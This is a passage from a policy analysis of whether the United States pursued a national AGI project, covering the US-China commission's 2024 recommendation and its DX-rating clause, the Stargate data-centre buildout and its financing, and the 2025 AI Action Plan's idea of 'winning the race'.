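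Michael Kuiken's account is better evidence because it identifies someone who brought the proposal to an official body. Kuiken, one of the 12 commissioners, had worked on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee and then advised Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled telling his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table" that they should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. His Democratic background doesn't fit well with the idea that the proposal came through Trump's circle.

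Kuiken didn't tell Axios where he got the idea. His remark that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" could have come from Aschenbrenner, but anyone following the leading AI companies' announcements might have said the same.

If the commissioners had worked from Aschenbrenner's essays, the recommendation would probably have included some of his more distinctive proposals, such as moving researchers to a secure site, merging the laboratories, or spending part of the lead over China on alignment. It includes none of them. Its two specific measures, multiyear contracts and a DX rating, come from defence procurement, which Kuiken, a former Armed Services staff member, would know well. He most likely took up an idea already circulating in Washington, which the essays had done a great deal to spread, and put it in terms that Congress could act on. A draft or a commissioner's recollection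 might yet show a more direct link.

### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Racing and acquiring are different goals. A race requires a rival, so the programme's pace would depend on what officials believed about China. They would have a reason to speed up whenever China seemed close, but it is unclear whether they should slow down if it fell far behind. "Acquiring" is looser. In defence procurement it usually means buying, so the government could arguably acquire AGI by contracting for access to a system that a company had built for its own customers, which would be a much smaller undertaking than a Manhattan Project.

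The definition of AGI makes it hard to tell when the programme would be finished, because it combines two standards, matching people and surpassing the best of them. Suppose a company with a federal contract delivers a model that does every kind of office and laboratory work as well as a competent professional, but no better. The company can claim its final payment because the programme has succeeded by the first standard, or ask for more money because it is still far from finished by the second.

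The wording also differs between versions. On USCC's *Recommendations* page, AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted that version in its report on the release. The PDF has "surpass", which is presumably what the commissioners meant. The slip changes little in practice, but it suggests that nobody checked the sentence very carefully, although the whole programme depends on it.

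The funding clause would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, and officials generally can't commit money that it hasn't yet provided. Multiyear authority lets an agency agree to several years of purchases in one contract, as the Pentagon does for submarines, and the agency usually owes the supplier compensation if Congress later cuts off the funds. A five-year contract is worth far more than a renewable one-year contract to a company deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a data centre that will take three years to build, because banks will lend against the longer contract.

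The commissioners didn't specify how much Congress should spend or what the companies would have to provide in return. They also left open who would own the finished system, whether the government would receive the model's weights, and whether a company could sell the same model to the public. A contractor could therefore meet the terms of the recommendation and keep the AGI, whereas in the Manhattan Project the government owned the plants and the bombs.

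### How a DX rating works

The remaining clause would direct the defence secretary to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that the Commerce Department runs under the Defense Production Act. Most military orders carry the lower rating, DO. A supplier that can't deliver all its orders on time has to fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then ordinary commercial ones. Suppliers must also accept rated orders, with a few exceptions, and put the same rating on the parts and materials they buy to fill them.

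Suppose a factory can build ten large electrical transformers a month. For June, a Navy shipyard has ordered three with a DO rating, and an electric utility and a hospital have ordered seven between them with no rating. A contractor for the AGI programme then places a DX order for six, also due in June. The factory builds those six, then the Navy's three, and can build only one for the utility and the hospital. If the contractor had ordered nine, the Navy would have got only one. The factory also puts the DX rating on its order for steel, so the steel mill makes one of its own customers wait. The utility can't successfully sue the factory for the delay, because the Defense Production Act protects suppliers that comply with a rated order.

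Officials have used the DX rating for much narrower purposes. In 2007, for example, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave it to the heavily armoured trucks that protected American troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. A truck programme needs a limited amount of steel, axles and tyres, whereas the AI "ecosystem" could include chips, memory, cooling equipment, gas turbines and much of the electricity grid. The Pentagon's most important programmes already use the rating, and extending it to so many more goods would make it less useful for each one. An order for a data centre would have the same priority as one for a missile submarine, and a supplier that couldn't meet both would have to schedule them by delivery date.

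A DX rating also would not settle which AI company should come first. If two laboratories held contracts under the programme and both wanted the same month's output of chips, officials would probably have to choose between them. That choice would affect which laboratory could train the larger model. The rating could therefore draw the government into directing the research, even if the government had only meant to speed up deliveries.

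The DX rating binds suppliers in the United States, but Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so the rating is weakest where the shortage might matter most. Washington could require an American chip designer to give the programme its next shipment, but it couldn't use the rating to make a factory in Taiwan start a new batch sooner.

### Whether this is a national AGI project

The recommendation clearly has three of the four features in the first section: AGI is the stated aim, the public would pay, and the project would have priority over other buyers. The fourth, state direction, is doubtful. The comparison with the Manhattan Project implies it, but the text doesn't name an agency, create the post of director or give officials any say over which models the companies train.

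Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. But officials such as General Groves still chose what the bomb project's contractors built. Whether the government or the companies would be in charge of an AGI project would depend on the terms of the contracts.

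An administration could therefore carry out the recommendation in two very different ways. It could appoint an official with Groves's powers, which would make the programme a national AGI project in the full sense. Or it could give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic large contracts and priority for chips, and leave the research to them. The second would be much closer to the subsidy in the first section's example, except that the government would have adopted AGI as its own aim. The recommendation permits both, so a member of Congress could support it without knowing which would follow.

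The commission's support for the proposal is also easy to overstate. All 12 commissioners voted for the 2024 report, and their letter to Congress describes a bipartisan consensus on its contents. But they voted on the report as a whole, with its 32 recommendations. A commissioner who cared mainly about Taiwan might have accepted an AGI programme for the sake of a united report. The commission also normally works by bipartisan agreement. Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

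The AGI programme came first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners considered most important, and MeriTalk called it their top recommendation. The letter doesn't say that the ten are in order of importance, but the commissioners must have known that readers would notice the first item most. Congress set up the commission to study the security implications of trade and economic relations with China. The second recommendation, to end the exemption from customs duty for goods worth less than $800, was ordinary trade policy and much closer to the commission's usual work than a programme to build AGI.

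### What evidence the report offered

On the day of publication, Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the United States should take this extremely seriously. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon and might benefit from the proposed spending. The next month Trump chose him for a senior post at the State Department, which gave the proposal a supporter inside the new administration.

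In *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that nothing in the roughly 800-page report supported Helberg's claim, and that far more people would read the short Reuters story, which repeated the claim without challenge. He asked why, if the commissioners had solid evidence, they hadn't put it in the report, but he didn't assert that China was not racing.

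The most obvious place for that evidence is Chapter 3, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which contains the recommendation. Its key findings on AI don't mention AGI. They describe the United States as leading in AI models and total computing power and, together with friendly countries, as having an advantage in advanced chips. They describe China as advancing rapidly, with "mixed success" overall, and as having many government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to develop advanced models. This last finding comes closest to Helberg's claim, but a country can fund advanced models to run factories, guide drones or sell advertising without trying to build a system that matches people at everything.

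The chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing on current and emerging technologies. Aschenbrenner published his essays four months later, so they can't have prompted the hearing. The chapter covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Its most worrying findings for the United States are on batteries, where China has a large advantage at every stage of production. Yet the commissioners asked for a crash programme in AI, where they thought the United States was ahead.

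A lead in models doesn't refute the recommendation. According to the chapter's abstract, a country with a lead in a key technology will shift the balance of power, particularly when being first brings a lasting advantage. That could justify the recommendation, and Kuiken relied on the same idea when he said the United States must be the "first mover" in AGI. If being first matters enough, even the country in front should speed up. But that argument depends on how much the winner would gain and how well a follower could catch up, and the chapter's key findings don't cover either question.

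The chapter has more evidence about whether state programmes work. The commission's staff recount how China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort called Project 596, and how later state programmes helped produce the Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. They also describe inefficiencies typical of central planning. The successes could support an American programme, but the chapter counts China's state-directed innovation system among the country's weaknesses. The commissioners therefore needed to explain why a state-led drive would suit American AI better, which the recommendation doesn't do.

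Kuiken's argument to his colleagues is the best reply to Lovely, though he didn't offer it as one. If China might be further ahead than American intelligence knows, the commissioners couldn't be expected to prove it was racing before they recommended action. Governments do prepare for threats they can't confirm. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in Washington with R1, a model close to the best American ones. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

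But the same reasoning would justify a Manhattan Project for every technology in which China might secretly be ahead, such as fusion power or biotechnology, and the United States can't run one for each. The possibility of a surprise is a strong reason to improve intelligence about Chinese AI, which would cost far less. It could also justify a crash programme if AGI was both near and decisive, as Aschenbrenner argued, but the commission would then have needed to defend those claims. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model with limited access to the best chips, which gives some support to Kuiken's warning about surprise but much less to Helberg's statement about China's aim.

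Translation is another reason to be careful with claims about that aim. Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the commission, that translators often use "artificial general intelligence" for a Chinese term that means broadly capable AI in official documents. Chinese officials who use the term don't necessarily mean a system equal to people. According to Luong, Beijing's aim is closer to raising productivity in particular industries. An American reader could easily mistake a promise to develop "AGI" in a translated plan for evidence of the race that the commissioners described in 2024.

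### What happened to the recommendation

In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and administration officials. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up once Congress finished reconciliation, the procedure it was using to pass Trump's tax and spending plans.

The resulting law, which Trump signed in July 2025, included the second recommendation on the commission's list, to repeal the duty exemption for goods under $800, with effect from July 2027. Many other people had campaigned for that change, so it doesn't prove that the commission has much influence, but it shows that a recommendation can become law when enough members of Congress want it. The law also provided some money for AI in science and defence, but it didn't create a programme to acquire AGI.

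Congress had still not created a national AGI project by December 2026, and neither an appropriation for one nor a DX rating for the AI industry appears to have followed. The missing DX rating is more significant, because the defence secretary could have granted it without a new law if the administration had wanted to put AI orders ahead of others. The administration may have seen little need, since private companies were already spending enormous amounts of their own money on chips.

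Within a year, the commission turned from AGI to quantum computing and related fields. In November 2025 it made 28 recommendations, including a national goal called "Quantum First" with a target date of 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its reasoning, which begins "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" and says the leader will control the encryption of the digital economy. The race framing was much the same as before, but this passage mentioned AI only in brackets. The commission had already asked for federal investment in quantum technology in 2024, as a lesser item in the chapter that contained the AGI programme.

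The first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a single agency for economic statecraft. It would combine several offices that handle export controls and sanctions, because China kept evading these restrictions. The agency might slow a rival down, but it wouldn't build anything itself.

By March 2026 the commission's staff were describing a contest over how widely AI is adopted. Luong's paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument fits poorly with the programme that the definition was meant to serve. Luong writes that American laboratories have bet on very large and expensive models, while China has bet that a country wins "not through a single breakthrough model but through ubiquitous adoption and iteration". Chinese companies publish their models' weights and charge little, so more people use the models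 and improve them. Factories and robots that run on these models also produce data that American companies can't easily copy.

Luong notes that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an index that combines several tests, and cost about a quarter as much in January 2026. If the contest depends on adoption, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose customers, technical standards and industrial data to China. Luong also argues that ever-larger models bring diminishing returns. That argument looks weaker now because the leading models have since improved quickly, though partly through better methods rather than size alone. The adoption argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns, but it does assume that the best model won't be so far ahead that price stops mattering. Aschenbrenner would dispute that assumption.

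The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. By then Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, so the proposal's original sponsor had more influence than in 2024. The report's AI chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, lists measures on AI, chips and data among the report's 30 recommendations, but no AGI programme. A new call for a Manhattan Project would have been hard to overlook, even in a summary that left out minor items.

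The commissioners now want independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight AI models (models whose weights anyone can download) when Americans use them in critical infrastructure, in national security or with sensitive personal data. A hospital that wanted to run a Chinese model on patient records, for instance, might have to get the model assessed first and renew its permit later. Suppliers would also have to disclose more about where a model came from. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission is worried about data and network security.

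The proposal on chips has more in common with the DX clause of 2024, since both concern who gets scarce parts first. The commissioners want Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China must certify that the sale won't take capacity the United States needs. This would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the specialised packaging that joins them together. The DX rating would have put an AGI programme ahead of other buyers, including American ones, whereas the certificate would put all American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, so a chatbot company could benefit as much as a weapons laboratory. The certificate requires no government project and very little public money.

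Kuiken continued to push for chip controls. On 3 December 2026 the USCC listed an appearance in which he and another commissioner, Leland Miller, argued that stronger enforcement was critical because China's own factories couldn't meet its demand for chips.

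## Stargate as a private buildout with federal help

Two months after the commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, a group of companies offered to pay for the data centres, the most expensive part of such an effort. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump introduced Stargate, a new company that would build computing capacity for OpenAI. Three executives joined him at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle.

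### The announcement

The partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman.

Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, presented the venture as a way to keep AI in the United States. He named China as a competitor and said the money would normally have gone to China. He promised 100,000 jobs almost immediately and asked Altman about cures for cancer, but he never mentioned AGI. Altman was pleased "for AGI to get built here", and Son expected AGI very soon, with superintelligence to follow. OpenAI's written announcement called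 Stargate a critical step towards AGI and a "strategic capability" for national security. None of the four speakers mentioned any danger from AI itself.

$500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year, almost exactly what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to now. But the partners had not raised the money. Son called the full sum a goal to reach within Trump's term. CTV News reported that the companies hadn't disclosed how they would contribute, and that they could borrow or find other investors. Elon Musk, who was advising Trump and suing OpenAI at the time, said they didn't have the money. Trump replied that he didn't know if they did, but "the government's not putting up anything", according to the Latin Times.

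### What the federal government supplied

The first federal contribution was publicity. Ellison said the project would be impossible without Trump, and Son said the partners wouldn't have gone ahead if Trump had lost the election. But Ellison also said ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start of construction there to the second quarter of 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency and before the election.

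Energy policy mattered more. Trump had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he promised further emergency declarations so that companies could build power stations next to their data centres. On-site power was useful because a large data centre can wait years for a grid connection.

Biden had made the offer of federal land in an executive order of 14 January 2025, which told the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites they could lease to AI developers. The developers would have to pay all the costs of building and running the data centres and match their electricity use with new clean power. When a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind the order, he said he wouldn't, because he wanted federal land opened up for data centres.

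Six months later, Trump replaced the earlier order with Executive Order 14318, which kept the offer of land but dropped the clean-power condition. He signed it on 23 July 2025 along with the AI Action Plan, which included its own proposals on infrastructure. He also told agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and for the power lines and gas pipelines that serve them.

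One clause of the July order went beyond permits and instructed the commerce secretary to start an initiative to support large projects financially, with options including loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. But the secretary could use only the funds and powers Congress had already provided. Congress also helped data-centre builders that month through a tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. Any business can use that deduction, whether or not its work relates to AGI.

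Congress appropriated no money for Stargate, and the government received no share in the company and no say in its research. The administration could have asked for a share in exchange for land or permits but apparently chose not to, although Trump had no objection to public ownership. Minutes after he introduced Stargate, he suggested that the United States take half of the video app TikTok in return for a permit to operate. In August 2025 his administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

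### OpenAI's requests for public support

OpenAI had wanted more than permits. It argued to officials that whoever builds the most computing power will lead in AI, and that China might build faster. The Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Announces $500 Billion in AI Infrastructure Investment* noted that Altman was already urging officials to support a buildout on these grounds when Trump returned to office.

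In March 2025 OpenAI repeated the argument in its submission to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan. The company warned that the American lead was narrow, and that investors' money would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States didn't attract it. It asked for faster permits, special economic zones for AI, and cheaper financing through measures such as tax credits and loans.

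In an October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI raised the electricity gap with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added only 51. OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment, and to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that make the equipment.

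The electricity figures cover whole national grids, and much of China's new capacity was solar panels, which produce nothing at night. The US-China commission found in 2024 that the United States led in total computing power. A shortage of electricity is a better argument for building power stations and transmission lines than for subsidising data centres, which private investors were already competing to finance.

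The debate over public money intensified on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" or guarantee could help finance AI chips. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips at 9% interest. With a guarantee, the lender might accept 6%, which saves the company $300 million a year. If officials expect a 5% chance of default and a loss of 40% of the loan in a default, the expected cost to the public is $200 million. A guarantee looks free at first because the government pays the lender nothing unless the borrower defaults, but federal budget rules normally require someone to cover the expected cost in advance.

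Friar withdrew the word "backstop" within hours and said OpenAI wasn't seeking one for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, though he still wanted to make permits and power generation easier. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

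Altman's denial did not cover every form of federal help. Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked for a tax credit for data centres, which, unlike a loan guarantee, costs the Treasury money even if every borrower repays. People also had reason to worry about a rescue, because Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its revenue to reach a rate of just over $20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

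In the same statement he suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, keep the profits and decide how to use it. He also liked the idea of a national reserve of computing power. These ideas were much closer to a national AGI project than anything Trump had announced in January. Sacks's answer dealt only with rescuing companies, and nothing came of them that year.

### The Ohio campus

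Federal help went furthest in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a plant that enriched uranium for weapons during the Cold War. The site was one of 16 federal sites that the government listed in 2025 as possible locations for data centres, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company. SB Energy agreed to pay for a faster clean-up of the site and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The department presented the project as a way to help the United States "win the AI race".

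The electricity is to come mainly from 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation, with $33.3 billion in funding from Japan. Reuters (2026) described this as part of a trade deal in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. Under terms the two governments agreed in September 2025, Japan provides the money, largely through state-backed lenders, while the American president selects the projects and the United States takes a share of the proceeds. The president therefore helped to power an AI campus by selecting a power station for Japanese public funding.

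OpenAI joined in August 2026 with a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre. OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it is ready to lease, using revenue and investors' capital, and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 (OpenAI, 2026).

Nvidia, which will supply all the chips for this project, is also its financial backstop. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandoned the lease and nobody else wanted it. For example, if the site's guaranteed value were $100 billion and SB Energy had to sell it for $70 billion, Nvidia would pay the remaining $30 billion. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that Nvidia could owe at most $105 billion on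 its initial commitment, and only if OpenAI failed to pay or became insolvent. Because this figure is a limit on possible losses, adding it to a total for AI investment counts money that Nvidia may never spend.

Nine months after Sacks refused a federal bailout, Nvidia, a private company with a strong interest in selling chips, had taken on much the same risk. Its shareholders would bear the first losses. But its initial commitment covers only 4.25 gigawatts of the campus, and the rest still needs financing.

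Local government is contributing too. In draft terms from November 2026, Pike County (2026) proposed exempting each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the county, its schools and other local bodies would receive about $1.5 billion if all 17 planned buildings were built.

### Gigawatts and dollars by late 2026

OpenAI's account of its progress is hard to follow because the target has changed. In January 2025 the partners promised to invest $500 billion and gave no figure for power. That summer, OpenAI announced a deal with Oracle for another 4.5 gigawatts and restated the promise as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. In September it added five sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, and said it expected to "secure" the full amount by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2025). By April 2026, OpenAI was describing the original commitment as one to secure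 10 gigawatts by 2029, and said it had already passed that target (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

A company can secure capacity by signing a contract for a building that doesn't exist yet. Twelve days before that statement, Epoch AI had counted 0.6 gigawatts in operation, all in Abilene, out of more than 9 gigawatts planned at seven sites, based on satellite images and company filings. One gigawatt is enough to power about a million American homes.

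| Site | Planned capacity | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.6 GW operating in April 2026; the other half due around November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Construction well under way in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Still under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | No power for computing in July 2026 |
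| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by February 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW for computing alone | Lease signed in August 2026; first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |

(The Pike County figure leaves out cooling and other overheads, which the rest include. OpenAI's announcement of the lease doesn't use the Stargate name.)

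The Abilene figure may have doubled since. IntuitionLabs, relaying an October 2026 update of Epoch AI's tracker, reported that four of the eight buildings were operating by midyear and the other four were structurally complete. Even with that doubling, Stargate would have had only about 1.2 gigawatts running at the end of 2026, nearly two years into a four-year plan. Epoch AI expects most of the capacity to arrive in late 2028 and thought in April that there was still time to finish by 2029, so this isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

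Spending on Stargate is harder to trace than its power capacity. OpenAI's September 2025 announcement put planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years, but its April 2026 statement gives no figure for spending. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a capital cost of $32.5 billion for the Milam County site, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the half of Abilene that was running in April would have cost roughly $16 billion. The true total must be higher, because builders had also spent money on unfinished sites, but it may well be far below the $100 billion that the partners said they would begin to deploy at once. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* gives a larger figure for Texas, but that is the value of data-centre projects under construction in the state, and Stargate accounts for only part of it.

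A president can speed up federal reviews, but states and towns mostly control air permits and zoning, so they could delay the work regardless of federal policy. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months in the autumn of 2026. When it resumed in November, it allowed 620 gas engines with about 2.6 gigawatts of capacity for the Shackelford County campus (Thomas 2026, Cleanview newsletter). The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until new rules were in place. Lordstown has banned future data centres. After the November elections, OpenAI promised to listen to communities (Combs 2026, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*).

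### Substitute or commercial venture

Stargate clearly has only one of the four features of a national AGI project, the stated aim, and that came from the companies. Trump adopted the aim of competing with China but left the aim of building AGI to Altman and Son. Federal financial support was limited to general tax breaks and the use of land, though Japan's funding for the Ohio power station is a borderline case. The government did not direct the research. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene as an ordinary commercial model and did not need any official's approval.

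Stargate also had weak priority for power and equipment. Quicker federal reviews helped, but grid queues were so long that at least three of the first seven sites were to have their own gas plants. Epoch AI expects these plants to save time but raise costs. Without a DX rating, the builders also had to compete with other buyers for transformers and turbines.

Some people may still see Stargate as a replacement for a national project. It was about the right size for one, it came two months after the commission's recommendation, and it let Trump claim a lead over China without asking Congress for anything. An official who then proposed a federal programme to build data centres would have had to explain why taxpayers should fund what SoftBank had already offered to pay for.

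But there is little sign that the administration was planning a state programme to build AGI in January 2025 that Stargate could have replaced. The draft order that Trump's allies had written the previous summer favoured industry-led agencies. Stargate also predated the commission's recommendation. RTÉ recalled that The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-centre project, with a supercomputer called Stargate due in 2028. It wasn't clear whether the White House announcement was an update of that plan, but the name, the customer and the purpose were the same.

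The partners have since behaved like businesses. In early 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts so that it could put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. The companies settled this between themselves, though a government that regarded Abilene as part of a national race would have had reason to object, or at least to ask which company could make better use of the power.

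Stargate is therefore much better described as a commercial venture, although it probably did make a public programme harder to argue for. The main complication is Ohio, where the government supplied the land and helped decide where the power station's money went. A shortage of cash at OpenAI would be a harder test of this description. Officials who thought of Stargate as the country's AGI project would feel obliged to rescue it, but Sacks had already refused in November 2025 on the grounds that the United States had at least five major AI developers and others would replace any that failed.

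## The 2025 AI Action Plan and what it means to win the race

Two days after he introduced Stargate, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to submit a plan for doing so. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, so that the agencies could drop any actions that hindered that goal.

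Dominance is a position relative to other countries, and a country can hold it without building any particular technology. The order doesn't define dominance or set a measure or date for it. It attributes American leadership to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and doesn't mention China or a race. Its definition of AI comes from an existing statute and covers both programs that recommend films and programs that do research.

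### The plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, signed the introduction with David Sacks, the AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The plan has 30 objectives under three headings, or pillars:

| Pillar | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI innovation | 15 | Less regulation, open-weight models, faster adoption by businesses and the armed forces |
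| Build American AI infrastructure | 8 | Quicker permits, a larger grid, American chip factories, secure data centres for military use |
| Lead in international AI diplomacy and security | 7 | Exports of American AI, stricter enforcement of chip controls, biosecurity |

The main drafter was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised the commission's Manhattan Project proposal in 2024. He joined the science office in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, according to MeriTalk. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left, he recalled that the draft was about three-quarters finished by late April. He had done most of the research before he took the job.

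Ball spent the next two and a half months winning over the agencies. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and to stop officials from rewriting each other's sections. He also used AI to predict their objections. The public had submitted more than 10,000 comments, including some from dairy farmers, but the plan left out agriculture.

The plan recommends more than 90 actions, a few for each objective. Ball described it as a "should" document with no "shalls", and he chose actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. This made the plan easier to carry out but ruled out anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because no agency had $100 billion in uncommitted funds.

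The three executive orders that Trump signed the same day do bind agencies. One requires them to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Another sets up a programme to promote exports of American AI, and the third speeds up permits for data centres.

### AGI in the text

The plan doesn't contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "Manhattan Project", although the commission had devoted its first recommendation entirely to AGI eight months earlier. The plan refers instead to "frontier" models and, in a passage on science, to "increasingly powerful general-purpose models" that might help to form hypotheses and design experiments. Its historical comparison is the space race.

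In June 2026, Ball said on the Cognitive Revolution episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had written both for the Washington of 2025 and for the same people a little later, once they took AGI more seriously and might reread the plan in that light. He regretted not being more explicit that the plan was about "generalist agents that can do all kinds of stuff".

The plan doesn't mention AGI, though some of the people involved may have had it in mind. But agencies can only carry out what is written, and the plan contains no instruction to pursue AGI. Sacks, who signed the introduction, was also openly sceptical about AGI within weeks of the plan's release.

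### Three ways to win

The United States could win an AI race in at least three senses. It could build AGI first. It could have the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that most of the world uses, and so set the technical standards. Or it could adopt AI fastest, so that its own hospitals, factories and armed forces get the most out of the technology.

Different countries could easily achieve these outcomes. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds the first AGI in 2028 but can run only a few copies, while most of the world's businesses still use American chips and models, and South Korea's factories and hospitals use AI more intensively than any other country's. China would then have won the race to AGI, the United States the race for the largest ecosystem, and South Korea the race to adopt AI.

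The plan mostly uses "winning the race" in the ecosystem sense. It opens by saying that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain both economically and militarily. Accordingly, the first objective of the diplomacy pillar is to export complete packages of American hardware, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. Part of the plan's argument for open-weight models is that other countries might adopt them as standards.

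Kratsios explained where this came from a week after the release, at the CSIS think-tank event *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). In Trump's first term, he had tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove telephone equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. They often refused because the West had no convenient package to replace it. He expects AI to matter more than telephone networks because governments will feed tax and health records into whichever models they choose. Under the export order, American development banks that know how to finance ports and aircraft would also learn to finance AI systems.

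Adoption is a close second priority in the AI Action Plan. The plan argues that slow uptake in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models, is the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It calls for a "try-first" culture in industry and access to frontier language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. It also asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how quickly American and rival security services adopt AI.

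The plan comes closest to describing a race to AGI when it states that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". It also sets the objective of remaining the "leading pioneer" of new breakthroughs. But a country can have the most powerful systems every year by releasing systems slightly better than its rivals', without ever building AGI.

The comparison with the space race therefore fits the plan badly. The space race had a finish line, the Moon landing, and its result was permanent. A country that leads in market share this year can lose the lead next year, so officials can always say that the race is still on. Delay also matters less in a contest for customers. A country that spent three months on safety testing would lose some sales, but it could lose everything if the first to reach AGI gained a decisive advantage. Officials haven't always distinguished between these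 two kinds of race. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks had equated calls for more safety measures with deliberately giving up the race.

### Why the administration preferred private companies

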